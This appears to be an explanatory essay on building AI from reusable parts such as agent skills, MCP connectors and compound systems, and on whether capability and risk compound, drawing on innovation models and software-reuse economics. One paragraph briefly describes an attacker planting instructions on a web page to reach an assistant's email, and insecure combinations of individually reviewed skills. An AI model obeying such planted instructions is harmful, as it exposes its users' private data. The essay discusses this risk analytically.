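# Combining modular AI components: whether capability compounds, and whether integration raises risk faster than the parts improve

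## What does it mean to build an AI system from reusable parts?

Modular AI development means building AI systems from parts that other systems also use: trained models, software libraries, search services, packaged instructions, and the programs that connect them. A company that wants an AI assistant for its accountants usually rents or downloads a model instead of training one, connects it to the company's files, and adds instructions for accounting tasks. One argument in AI forecasting is that this way of building affects both how fast AI advances and how dangerous it becomes. On this view, reusable parts make each new system cheaper to build, and combining them can bring gains out of proportion to any one part, so danger can grow faster than the parts improve.

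A coding agent, such as Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic, shows how such parts fit together. It takes a request in plain language, then reads files, changes them and runs commands until the job is done. Its central part is a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The harness is an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly, keeps a record of what has happened and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. It also connects the model to tools. A search tool takes a query and returns matching pages or lines of code, and a code runner executes a command and returns the command's output. Users may also install skills, which are folders of instructions and small programs for particular kinds of task.

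Suppose a user wants an agent to fill in a PDF form. Claude can read PDFs but has little ability to edit them without help, and Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a PDF skill that adds this ability. The model's context (the text it can take in at one time) initially holds its standing instructions, the user's message, and the name and a short description of every installed skill. The PDF skill's description fits the request, so the model outputs a command to open the skill's main file. The code runner executes the command, and the file's text enters the context. That text refers to a second file with directions for filling in forms, and the model opens it the same way. The skill also includes a short program that extracts a form's fields. The model can have the code runner execute this program without loading either the program or the PDF into the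 context.

Nearly everything that passes between the model and the other parts is text. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, break the cycle into decision, execution and reasoning. The agent selects a skill, the skill runs, and the agent works the output into its context before selecting the next one. The model connects the PDF skill to whatever skill comes next during the task, using descriptions written in ordinary language, so no programmer has to connect them in advance. With a conventional software library, a human programmer reads the documentation and writes the connecting code.

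### The terms

A component is a part that more than one system can use. The model and the PDF skill in the example are both components. A script that someone wrote for one website and never used again is not a component, even if it works well.

An interface is the agreed way for one component to pass data or requests to another. A prominent example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024 to give AI assistants a uniform way to reach business tools, development environments and data sources (Faisal, *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*, 2026). A company can write one connector for its database, and any assistant that supports the protocol can then use it. Much of an interface consists of rules about routine details, such as what each request must contain. Since July 2026, each MCP request has carried all the details a server needs to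 process it. Any available server can therefore take any request, which makes it easier to add capacity (Agentic AI Foundation, *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless*, 2026).

A shared interface also lets a builder replace one component without changing the rest. The software engineering test DeepSWE uses this to run every model in the same harness. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, solved 69% of the tasks at an average cost of $3.99 each, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. The figures come from a report by Hugging Face, the main online platform for sharing models, which the Chinese technology desk 凤凰网科技 summarised in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). A builder whose harness can run either model might save most of the bill by switching from Claude to GLM, and lose about one point of performance, at least on tasks like these.

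Integration means connecting components so that they act as one system, and also the result of doing so. In a coding agent, much of the integration is in the harness, which some writers call a scaffold. Skills were at first specific to Anthropic's products, but in December 2025 the company published the format as an open standard. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* now lists more than a dozen agents that accept skills from it, including the rivals Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Users can install skills with a single command.

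The name for the whole assembly, "compound AI system", dates from February 2024, when Matei Zaharia and colleagues published a post on the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research blog. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) gives their definition as systems that tackle AI tasks "using multiple interacting components". They argued that better performance was increasingly coming from such systems rather than from single models.

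Later writers have tried to pin the definition down. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) represents a compound AI system as a function

f(L, C, D)

where L stands for the language models, C for the other components and D for the design that determines how they interact. D has a place of its own because the same models and tools, connected differently, make a different system. The same survey leaves out fine-tuning (further training of a model on narrower data) when nothing else joins the model, since that only refines L.

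Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, use training to distinguish a compound AI system from a single model. They define a compound AI system as at least one AI model plus data processing outside the model that was not learned in the model's training. They test this definition on the "mixture of experts" design, in which only parts of a network are active for any one input. If a single training process produces both the experts and the gate that chooses among them, the result is one model. If developers train eight models independently and a separate gate chooses among them, the result is a compound AI system, though a user might see no difference.

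This definition is broad. Schiestle and Imbrie accept that a program that only rewrites the user's question before passing it to the model makes a compound AI system, and by that standard a great many AI products qualify. We therefore learn little from knowing that a product is a compound system. It is more useful to ask where an improvement came from. Component progress is improvement in the parts themselves, above all in the trained models. Integration gain is improvement from connecting parts differently while the model stays the same.

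Integration gains and component progress can be hard to separate over time, because developers often build an ability around a model first and train it into a model later. Schiestle and Imbrie give the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user prompts the model to write out its reasoning step by step. It led to OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason that way. The integration gain had become component progress, so anyone who adds up the two has to avoid counting it twice.

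### How many parts exist

Skills have existed only since October 2025. Li and colleagues report that by June 2026 the registry SkillsMP had indexed over 1.9 million public skill files, collected automatically from the code-sharing site GitHub. ClawHub, a marketplace that reviews skills for security before listing them, held over 65,000. The smaller number is probably the better guide to what a careful builder would install, since an automatic collection is likely to include copies and abandoned drafts.

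Models are even more numerous. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 in autumn 2026. Many of these are adaptations of other models on the site, so a component can itself be the product of earlier reuse. Developers have derived more than 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to 凤凰网科技.

Tool connectors are fewer, but their use is growing quickly. According to Faisal, over 10,000 MCP connectors were available for Claude in November 2026. By then, developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 700 million times a month, up from roughly 90 million a year earlier. Downloads are a loose measure, because automated processes fetch the same package repeatedly. Requests that reach a tool are a better one. The Agentic AI Foundation reported that these requests from ChatGPT users were at 98 times their January level in August 2026, though a multiple that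 large usually means the starting point was low. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), who maintain the protocol, count more than 2,500 contributors to the protocol itself in *Two Years of MCP Builders*.

These totals matter to the forecasting argument because of an old idea that new inventions are largely combinations of existing ones. But a part that nobody uses adds little. Hugging Face's figures for summer 2026, which the financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), show that 85.6% of the models on the platform had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while 1.5% of the model repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. The platform then had 2.96 million public models, so almost all downloads went to about 44,000 of them. That is still a large stock of parts, but it is only about one-seventieth of the total.

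### Three separate claims

The argument about modular AI is really three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The cost claim is that reuse lowers the cost of each new system. Anthropic makes a version of this claim when it recommends that people specialise one general agent with skills, which are already packaged know-how, instead of building "fragmented, custom-designed agents for each use case". The claim would be supported if the hours or dollars spent per system fell as shared parts accumulated, including the time builders spend making the parts fit.

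The capability claim is that combining components produces disproportionate gains. Schiestle and Imbrie write that compound AI systems outperform the base model and can also make new tasks possible. The PDF form is a small example. A program that extracts form fields cannot determine what belongs in them, and a model with no tools can generate the right entries but cannot save a completed file. Together, they can fill in the form and save it.

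The risk claim is that integration can raise risk faster than improvements to the components do. It is harder to test than the other claims because it compares two rates. Testing it requires knowing both how much more dangerous a connected system is than an isolated model and how much danger better models would have added over the same period.

Reusable parts could make AI systems cheaper to build without making them more capable. For example, a firm might take three months to build its first customer service agent and only a week to assemble its fiftieth from stock parts, yet the fiftieth might answer questions no better than the first.

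The capability claim can hold even when the cost claim fails. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, was a compound AI system with two neural networks, one to propose moves and one to judge positions. Combined with a search procedure, the networks played far better than either did alone. But DeepMind's engineers had built the system only for Go, and most of their work would not have directly helped someone building a translation program, for example.

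An assistant that can read its user's email can become riskier when it gains a tool for browsing the web. The tool may save the user a few minutes a day, but it may also give a stranger who plants instructions on a web page a route to the user's messages. The gain in usefulness is modest and the cost of building the assistant may not have changed, but the exposure is new. Li and colleagues found similar routes among skills that had each passed a security review. These are examples of compositional risk, a hazard that a combination has but none of its parts has alone.

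Conversely, systems could become cheap and far more capable while risk grew more slowly, if builders added checks at the interfaces as fast as they added connections, or if most of the new systems did harmless work. The claim that integration raises risk faster than the parts improve compares two rates, so it could become true just because progress on models slowed down, even if people integrated them the same way as before.

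The claims are still related. If the cost claim holds, more people will build more systems, and total harm could rise even if no single system is riskier than before.

### One-off, additive and compounding gains

None of the three claims specifies how the gains change over time, and a forecast depends heavily on that. Suppose a team finishes ten systems a year, and shared parts raise its output to twelve in the first year. Its output in later years depends on the kind of gain.

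| Systems finished per year | Start | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off gain | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Additive gains | 10 | 12 | 16 | 30 |
| Compounding gains | 10 | 12 | 17.3 | 61.9 |

In the one-off case, the team adopts a shared harness and makes no further improvements. It still builds two extra systems every year, or twenty over the decade, so a saving can last a long time without compounding. In the additive case, the team gains another useful part each year, and each part adds two systems to its yearly output. Growth compounds when each gain makes the next one larger or easier to achieve. In the table's compounding case, the systems the team has already built help it build the next ones, so its yearly output grows by 20% each year and reaches about 61.9 systems after ten years (10 × 1.2¹⁰).

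After one year the three cases are identical. After three years the compounding team is only 8% ahead of the additive one, a difference that any realistic measure of software output could miss. Agent skills are little more than a year old, so the shape of their growth curve cannot yet show whether they compound. It makes more sense to look for the mechanism of compounding, which is systems that help produce the next round of parts. There are some signs of this. 凤凰网科技 reports that in September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the new repositories on Hugging Face. It is unclear how many of those repositories anyone used, and most models on the platform never reach 200 downloads.

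## How fast does the number of possible systems grow as parts accumulate?

A gain compounds when finished systems become parts for the next ones. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004), the economist W. Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak described a simulation in which reusing finished systems is the only practical way to build anything complicated.

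The technologies in this world are logic circuits, which take in and put out ones and zeros. The simulation starts with one kind of circuit, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. It also has a list of needs, such as comparing or adding two numbers, and a table of correct outputs for each need. At each step, the program randomly picks between two and twelve existing circuits, wires them together at random and checks the result against the tables. It keeps a new circuit that comes closer to meeting some need than any existing circuit does, or that does the same job more efficiently. Later steps can then pick the new circuit as a single part.

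Most of the combinations were useless, but within 250,000 steps, different runs had produced circuits that add two 4-bit numbers, check whether two 4-bit numbers are equal, or combine eight inputs at once. Arthur's *An Experiment in Evolution* gives the computing time for those steps as about 20 hours. When Arthur and Polak limited the list of needs to those useful for addition, the program built an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. More than 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ different functions have the same 16 inputs and 9 outputs as that adder, so a program that guessed at finished designs would have had no realistic chance of finding the right one.

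The program succeeded because it could build useful intermediate circuits first, such as the full adder, which adds two bits and a carried bit, as a person does in one column of a sum. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the list of needs but kept the other addition needs, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. It could still wire up a full adder, but was no longer rewarded for that circuit in its own right.

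The kind of need also mattered. The program did worse when Arthur and Polak replaced the intermediate needs with random tables of the same size. Addition suits this way of building because a large adder is mostly a small adder repeated. When a goal has no such pattern, the builder has little to reuse.

This suggests that a large stock of AI components is not enough unless someone also wants the intermediate products. For example, people want a skill that fills in PDF forms whether or not it later becomes part of an automated accounts department. Progress may also be uneven. Arthur describes long stretches of little progress that ended when a key circuit appeared. A full adder might take some 32,000 steps to appear, after which adders for two, three and four bits would follow fairly quickly.

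### Counting the products a collection can make

The simulation gives no general rule for how the number of possible products grows. In *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016) looked for one by imagining a universal recipe book that lists every working product and its components. A builder who owns some of these components can make a product only if they own every component it needs.

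Suppose the world contains N components, the builder owns a random n of them, and a certain product needs c. Write C(N, n) for the number of ways to choose n things from N. That is how many collections the builder might have. A collection that can make the product must include its c components, plus n − c others from the remaining N − c, so there are C(N − c, n − c) such collections. The chance that the builder can make the product is therefore

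C(N − c, n − c) / C(N, n) = C(n, c) / C(N, c)

The expected number of c-component products the builder can make is this chance multiplied by the number of such products in the book. Only C(n, c) changes as the collection grows, so the expected number rises in proportion to it. Fink and Teimouri (2019) give this exact law in *The mathematical structure of innovation*. When n is much larger than c, C(n, c) is close to nᶜ/c!. Doubling the collection then roughly doubles the expected number of makeable products with one component, quadruples the number with two and multiplies the number with ten by about a thousand.

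Fink and colleagues applied the idea to 56,498 recipes from three databases, which use 381 ingredients in total. A kitchen with a random third of the ingredients can make only 597 of the recipes on average, or about 1%. The chance that it can make a given recipe falls from one in three for a single ingredient to about one in nine for two and, by the exact formula, about one in 75,000 for ten.

Tripling the ingredients multiplies the number of recipes by about 95. This disproportionate gain supports part of the case for modular AI, but it is tiny next to the growth in possible combinations. The small kitchen has 2¹²⁷ possible sets of ingredients and the large one has 2³⁸¹, an increase by a factor of about 3 × 10⁷⁶. Inferring the number of useful systems from the number of combinations would therefore greatly overstate the gain. If no useful product needs more than ten components, the number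 of makeable products grows at most like the tenth power of the number of parts, which is very fast but slower than exponential growth in the long run.

Fink and colleagues also studied 1,158 software products listed on the site StackShare and the 993 development tools used to make them. They ranked each tool by how many of the products a firm could make with its collection of tools included it. The most useful tools for a young firm with 40 tools differed significantly from those for an established firm with 160. As the collection grew, JavaScript and the version-control program Git rose in the ranking, while Google Apps and the email service SendGrid fell.

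A part used mostly in complicated products seems less useful until the other parts are available. In the kitchen example, cayenne appears in 7,950 recipes and cocoa in 4,801, so cayenne is more useful to a cook who has every ingredient. But cayenne recipes average 10.6 ingredients and cocoa recipes 7.2. With the small kitchen's ingredients, the cook can make about 0.5% of the cayenne recipes (roughly 40 dishes) and 1.8% of the cocoa recipes (roughly 86).

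In the software data, a builder who always chose the tool that immediately added the most products led by about a factor of ten early on, but a builder who chose tools for their value in a full collection later overtook them. Early download counts may therefore be a poor guide to which AI components will matter most once many more exist.

Fink and colleagues got these results by taking a list of finished products, removing tools and counting the products that remained, not by observing firms as they acquired tools over the years. The count also assumes that a builder who owns the right parts has the product, with no work needed to join them, and it gives a trivial program the same weight as a major one. It is best read as a measure of how the number of options grows, not of what each option costs or is worth.

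### The theory of the adjacent possible

Fink's recipe book is fixed, and so is the list of components. The theory of the adjacent possible (TAP) drops both limits and lets each new thing join the stock of parts. The biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced the term "adjacent possible" for the things that lie one step beyond what exists now. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, write the theory as

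M(t+1) = M(t) × (1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ × C(M(t), i), summed over i from 2 to M(t)

M(t) is the number of different things that exist at step t. A fraction μ of them disappears at each step, as horse-drawn carriages mostly did when cars arrived, so the first term counts the survivors. C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i things from those M(t) things, so it counts pairs when i is 2 and triples when i is 3. αᵢ is the fraction of those combinations that produce something new in one step. It usually falls as i rises, because larger combinations are harder to make work. The sum adds up the new things from combinations of every size.

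If every combination succeeds and nothing disappears, a world that starts with two things has 3 after one step, then 7, then 127, then about 10³⁸. With lower success rates, the number of things barely grows for a long time, then rises sharply. Cortês and colleagues found that a world starting with two things, with a 1% success rate for combinations of every size, passed ten billion things after 85 steps. With a 0.01% success rate, it took 7,800 steps.

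Disappearance does surprisingly little to slow this growth. In the 1% case, losing 0.1% of the stock per step delays the explosion only from step 85 to step 94. If 1% is lost per step, the collection dies out. The threshold between the two outcomes is 0.5%, and even a loss rate just under it only delays the explosion to step 686. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) proved in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* that a version with random arrivals and losses always ends in either explosion or extinction.

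Most of this behaviour remains if things combine only in pairs. M things form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, which is about M²/2 when M is large. If a fraction a of the pairs yields something new per step and nothing disappears, then

dM/dt = aM²/2

Dividing by M² and integrating from a starting stock of M₀ gives 1/M₀ − 1/M = at/2, which rearranges to

M(t) = M₀ / (1 − aM₀t/2)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 2/(aM₀), where M goes to infinity. With a = 0.01 and M₀ = 10, that happens at step 20. The table compares this growth with exponential growth that starts from the same stock at the same speed.

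| Step | Pairs-only equation | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 16.5 |
| 15 | 40 | 21.2 |
| 18 | 100 | 24.6 |
| 19 | 200 | 25.9 |
| 20 | infinite | 27.2 |

Each doubling of the stock takes half as long as the one before (ten steps, then five, then two and a half), whereas under exponential growth the doubling time stays constant. The point at which the stock becomes infinite depends slightly on the details of the model. If pairs are counted exactly and new things arrive at random, the formula of Steel and colleagues gives an average of about 22 steps.

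Such an explosion is hard to predict from earlier trends. Cortês and colleagues studied a version in which most new things are modifications of a single older thing and combinations are rare. Growth is almost perfectly exponential until the combinations take over, and then it turns sharply upward, so a curve fitted to the early data would miss the change.

### What the fit to history shows

No real quantity becomes infinite, so an equation like this must stop being accurate before the date on which it predicts an infinite value. It could still be accurate for earlier periods, and several researchers have compared it with historical data.

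Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, matched a version of the equation to world output from AD 1 to 2015, allowing combinations of at most four goods. The model produced a long flat period and then a steep rise. They concluded that people who kept tinkering at the same rate would eventually reach the Industrial Revolution without any special cause, such as British institutions or culture.

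The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The model has nine parameters, and the team chose several of them to make it fit. It starts the world economy of AD 1 with either 50 or 88 distinct goods, far fewer than a single Roman city would have had. The team also fed historical population figures into the model instead of deriving them, so some of the upward bend in output came from the data. The exercise shows that an unchanging process can produce a steep rise without a sudden cause, but not that this process produced the Industrial Revolution.

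The economist Arthur Diamond makes a related objection in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* (2026). He calls the equation a curve-fitting exercise and argues that the success rates cannot be constants, since they depend on laws, funding and the persistence of inventors. Koppl and colleagues accept that theft and expropriation lower the chance of success, but reply that even a very low chance eventually leads to takeoff. That reply may be enough to explain why takeoff happened, but it is little help to a forecaster, because in the TAP equation a success rate ten times lower makes the explosion take about ten times as long to arrive.

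Patents offer a more direct test. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, fitted a pairs-type equation to US patents from 1980 to 2010. In the fitted equation, the number of patents becomes infinite in 2027. But during the industrial revolution, the rate of new patents was roughly proportional to the number already granted, and for most of the twentieth century it was closer to proportional to the square root of that number.

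Since then, patents have grown more slowly than the fitted curve predicted. By 2019, the curve implied that the total number of patents should be growing by about 11% a year. According to *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022), the US patent office granted 390,000 patents that year, less than 4% of the more than ten million it had already issued. A famous older forecast of the same kind has also failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated, partly as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, but population growth has been slowing since about 1970.

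Solé and colleagues found that if people stop drawing on an invention once enough newer ones have appeared, growth looks explosive at first but then becomes linear. The number of usable parts stops rising even though the total number invented keeps going up. If use declines only gradually, so that very old inventions still contribute now and then, explosive growth remains possible. AI components probably fall out of use relatively quickly, since developers often replace a model within a year and may have to rewrite the instructions they tuned to it.

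The longest record of actual products supports the same conclusion. Taalbi (2022), in *Long-run patterns in the discovery of the adjacent possible*, studied new products from the Swedish engineering industry between 1908 and 2016. The rate of innovation rose in proportion to the number of past innovations, which gives exponential growth at most. If it had risen more than proportionally, the firm with the most past innovations would eventually have produced nearly all the new ones, which did not happen. The share of innovations that were new types of product also fell over time. These findings are compatible with invention by combination, but they count against the idea that the number of inventions follows the number of possible combinations.

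### Limits on testing

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, gives the best-known explanation for the gap. He compares research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plants to get better ones. The station soon has more possible crosses than it can ever grow, and its progress then depends on how many it can grow and evaluate. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones.

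A laboratory that can test 1,000 pairs of parts a year can test all 45 pairs from 10 parts in a few weeks. With 45 parts, it has 990 pairs to test, about a year's work. With 200 parts, it has 19,900 pairs, about 20 years' work. After about the 45th part, each new part adds to the list of untested pairs without increasing the number of results per year, unless the laboratory gets better at choosing what to test.

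The gap between possible and actual combinations is large. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, a 2014 study of US patents, reports that only a small subset of the possible combinations of the patent office's technology codes ever became inventions. Many of the missing combinations are surely worthless. When the economist George Akerlof heard about the vast number of possible recipes, he is said to have asked, "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!" But some of the missing combinations may be good ideas that nobody has tried.

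### Why the best combination improves slowly

The story about Akerlof comes from an earlier draft of *Recipes and Economic Growth*, in which Jones (2020) asks what would happen if researchers could evaluate every combination. He treats the value of each combination as a random draw. People use only the best combination they have found, so only the highest draw matters.

If the values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, about one draw in 2.7 exceeds 1, one in 7.4 exceeds 2, and one in 22,000 exceeds 10. The expected best of K draws is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which is close to ln K + 0.58. If each of N parts can be included or left out, there are K = 2ᴺ combinations.

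| Parts | Possible combinations | Expected value of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.5 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 14.4 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 28.3 |
| 80 | about 10²⁴ | 56.0 |

Each new part doubles the number of possible combinations and adds about 0.69 to the expected value of the best one, however many parts there already are. Going from 20 to 40 parts therefore multiplies the number of combinations by about a million but only roughly doubles the expected value of the best one.

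Jones argues that the value of the best combination grows at the same percentage rate as the number of parts researchers have fully explored. If that number grows by 20% a year, so does the value. Growth therefore need not be slow, but it compounds only if the number of fully explored parts does too.

Much depends on how rare the very good combinations are, that is, on the tail of the distribution. A table in Jones's later slides covers several cases. For a normal distribution, doubling the number of parts raises the best value by only about 40%. A Pareto distribution, which often describes city sizes and large fortunes, has a much thicker tail. With a typical exponent of 2, going from 20 to 40 parts would make the best value about a thousand times larger. Someone who expects explosive gains from combining AI components needs to argue that the value of combinations follows roughly this kind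 of distribution, because the number of combinations alone does not establish it.

Jones's model also assumes that each draw is independent, but real combinations are related. A better language model improves almost every system that contains it, and someone who finds one good combination learns something about similar ones. In the extreme case of Arthur and Polak's circuits, a search through useful intermediate parts succeeded where a random search over complete designs would have failed. Builders can therefore do better than the figures in the table when good systems resemble one another, but nobody has measured a distribution for AI systems that would show how much better.

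### Which combinations are worth keeping as parts?

A builder can also improve the odds of completing a product by packaging a useful combination of parts as a single part. If three of a product's eight components come already joined, the product needs only six parts. Under the counting law, a builder who owns a third of all parts is then about nine times as likely to have all the parts needed. Agent skills package parts in this way.

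But packaging a combination as a single component also adds one more component to choose from. Fink and Teimouri worked out when the benefit outweighs this drawback. They replaced a combination of components with a single new component wherever it appeared, then calculated whether a random collection of the same number of components could now make more products. They did this for English words made of letters, recipes made of ingredients, and medical treatments that combine several drugs.

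| | Combinations of up to five components | Combinations worth turning into a component | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 128,413 | 4,426 | 3.4% |
| Cooking | 65,157,341 | 9,839 | 0.015% |
| Drugs | 3,130 | 1,381 | 44% |

In language and cooking, very few combinations were worth packaging. Drug treatments were different, perhaps because the data include only combinations that doctors already use and most of these are small. In all three fields, at least 96% of the worthwhile combinations were themselves complete products, such as whole words. This agrees with Arthur and Polak's simulation, where the best building blocks were circuits that already did something useful.

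Fink and Teimouri turned the most helpful pair of components into a single new component and repeated the process 20 times, so that later pairs could include earlier ones. The number of products that could be made rose by a factor of between 2 and 28, depending on the field. Combining too many components this way reduces the number. They compare this to a child who glues so many toy bricks together that too few loose ones are left to finish anything.

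The comparison with AI is imperfect, because developers choose components rather than drawing them at random from a box. Unneeded skills are still a drawback, because every installed skill lengthens the list the model has to choose from. A huge registry may therefore be less useful to a developer than a few hundred skills that each do a complete and common job. The gain from 20 packages also comes from a fixed list of products, so it cannot show whether the next 20 would help as much.

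### Can AI make testing cheap enough?

If Weitzman is right that testing is the bottleneck, then a technology that picks out or tests promising combinations cheaply could matter more than any number of new parts. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, built a growth model around this possibility. In the model, a researcher who can draw on a certain amount of knowledge faces Z possible combinations, and the rate of new discoveries is

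β × (Z^θ − 1) / θ

Here β sets the overall pace, and θ, a number from 0 to 1, measures how well a larger number of combinations translates into discoveries. When θ is zero, the formula becomes β × ln Z, and discoveries grow with the logarithm of the number of combinations, much as the best value does in Jones's table. When θ is above zero, discoveries eventually explode. Agrawal and colleagues argue that AI could raise θ by predicting which combinations are likely to work. Their example is Atomwise, a company whose software predicts which molecules might become drugs. Such predictions are a good reason to expect faster discovery, but they don't show whether θ is above zero, which determines whether growth is steady or explosive.

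More recent work gives some evidence that AI can narrow the search. According to *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026), patent language contains traces of new technology combinations before any patent joins them. A model that picks up these traces can help predict what people will combine next, though predicting what would be worth combining is harder. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) treats AI as a way to help connect distant fields, where each attempt is less likely to succeed.

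A prediction still needs to be tested, and some tests take far longer than others. Arthur and Polak could check any circuit against a table in a fraction of a second and be certain of the answer. Much software is almost as easy to check, because a program either passes its automated tests or fails them, and AI systems already use such tests to design harnesses for other models. A new drug must finally be tested in patients, which takes years however quickly the software proposed the molecule. An AI assistant for accountants falls between the two, since some of its mistakes may not be found until the next audit.

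Even very cheap tests soon become unaffordable as combinations get larger. The 65,000 or so skills on ClawHub form about 2.1 billion pairs. At one cent per test, trying every pair once would cost about $21 million, which a large company could afford. Testing all of the roughly 46 trillion triples would cost about $460 billion. These estimates cover only tests of usefulness, which would not find pairs that are dangerous together.

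AI therefore relaxes Weitzman's limit most for small combinations and where tests are quick and reliable. The gain depends on how common very good combinations are. If the value of combinations follows Jones's exponential distribution, a laboratory that increases its tests from a million combinations to a trillion finds a best system about twice as good. A good predictor helps in much the same way as more tests, because it lets the laboratory skip combinations it would have rejected. To do much better than that, the AI would have to find patterns that lead from good combinations to other good ones, or add new parts to the collection.

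## Does reuse make each new software system cheaper to build?

Someone has to pay to make each part, although Fink's recipe book treats a product as free once a builder owns all the parts. A part that strangers can use costs more than one written for a single system because it needs documentation, wider testing, and settings for cases its author may never meet. Later builders pay only to fit the part into their own systems. As more systems share the initial cost, the average cost per system falls toward the cost of fitting the parts and doing the work unique to each system.

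### When a reusable part pays for itself

Frakes and Terry (1996), in *Software Reuse*, describe a formula for this that Gaffney and Durek proposed in 1989. With the terms slightly rearranged, it is

C = (1 − R) + R × (b + E/n)

C is the cost of a system, where writing everything from scratch would cost 1. R is the fraction of the system that consists of shared parts. E is the cost of making a part reusable, relative to writing an ordinary version, and n is the number of systems that share this cost. b is the cost of fitting the part into one system, again relative to writing it new. Reuse saves money when b + E/n is less than 1, which means that

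n > E / (1 − b)

IBM's estimates were 1.5 for E and 0.2 for b, which gives a break-even point of 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9 uses. Suppose a part would cost $100,000 to write for one system. A reusable version would cost $150,000, plus $20,000 to fit it into each system. If the company uses it in only one system, it spends $170,000 instead of $100,000. With two systems, it spends $190,000 instead of $200,000, and with ten, $350,000 instead of $1 million.

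The saving on a whole system is smaller because some of the system is new. The table uses IBM's estimates and assumes that shared parts make up 60% of each system.

| Systems sharing the parts | Cost per system (all new code = 100) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 142 |
| 2 | 97 |
| 5 | 70 |
| 10 | 61 |
| 100 | 53 |
| No limit | 52 |

The break-even point depends mostly on how much work the builder still has to do. If a builder reuses only the source code and has to redo the requirements, design and testing, Gaffney and Durek put b at 0.85. With E at 1.5, the part must then be used in ten systems to break even. If the builder can also reuse the requirements and design, b falls to 0.08 and two systems are enough. More complex components also need more uses to break even. In a 1991 study of a project in the programming language Ada, Favaro calculated that simple structures such as stacks and lists paid for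 themselves after two uses, a component for graphs after about five, and the most complex component after thirteen.

Frakes and Terry warn that nobody had derived the cost models of the time from data or validated them against it. Some later figures from companies are in the same range. *Quality, productivity and economic benefits of software reuse* (Mohagheghi and Conradi, 2007), a review of industrial studies, cites Hewlett-Packard's finding that a reusable part cost 111% as much as an ordinary one to create and 19% as much to integrate. By the formula, such a part breaks even on its second use. But one of the company's two reuse programmes recovered its costs only in the second year and the other only in the sixth, so years may pass before a part is used a second time.

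### Modules as options

Dividing a system into parts can also make it cheaper to improve. The economists Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark analyze this in terms of options. An option is a right without an obligation. A designer who pays for a new version of a part can adopt it if it is better and otherwise keep the old one. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, they write Q(k) for the expected value of the best of k parallel attempts.

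Suppose each attempt to redesign a whole system changes its value by a random amount, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If every attempt is worse than the existing design, the builder keeps the existing design and gains nothing. The expected gain is then about 0.40σ from one attempt and about 1.97σ from the best of 25, so making 25 times as many attempts yields about five times the gain.

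Now suppose that the system consists of 25 equal modules, and that changing one has no effect on the others. Variances of independent quantities add, so each module has a variance of σ²/25 and a standard deviation of σ/5. The best of 25 attempts at one module gains 1.97σ/5 on average, and 25 modules together gain 25 times that, or about 9.8σ. With j modules and k attempts at each, the expected gain is

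σ × √j × Q(k)

The next table gives the gain relative to a single attempt at the undivided design.

| Attempts at each part | Undivided design | 25 modules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 14.7 |
| 25 | 4.9 | 24.6 |

If redesigning a module costs one twenty-fifth as much as redesigning the whole system, the two columns in each row cost the same. One attempt at every module therefore costs a twenty-fifth as much as 25 attempts at the whole design, and it gains slightly more. This saving doesn't require anyone else to reuse the modules.

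Modularity also avoids some of the limits on testing that Weitzman described. There are about 10³⁵ ways to combine 25 versions of each of 25 modules, but the builder needs to test only 625 module designs if the best version of each module is best whatever the others are. That is true only if the modules are independent. A search tool that scores highest on its own may return results in a format that the rest of an AI assistant handles badly, in which case the builder has to test combinations.

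The calculation also leaves out the cost of dividing the system into modules. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) approximates the value of a modular system by adding up the net option values of its modules and subtracting the cost of creating the modular architecture. A module's option value depends on how much its design could vary in quality, what each experiment costs, and how visible the module is to the rest of the system. Replacing a highly visible module usually means changing others. By these standards, a language model in a shared harness, as in the DeepSWE test, is a good candidate for replacement.

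### What studies of reuse found

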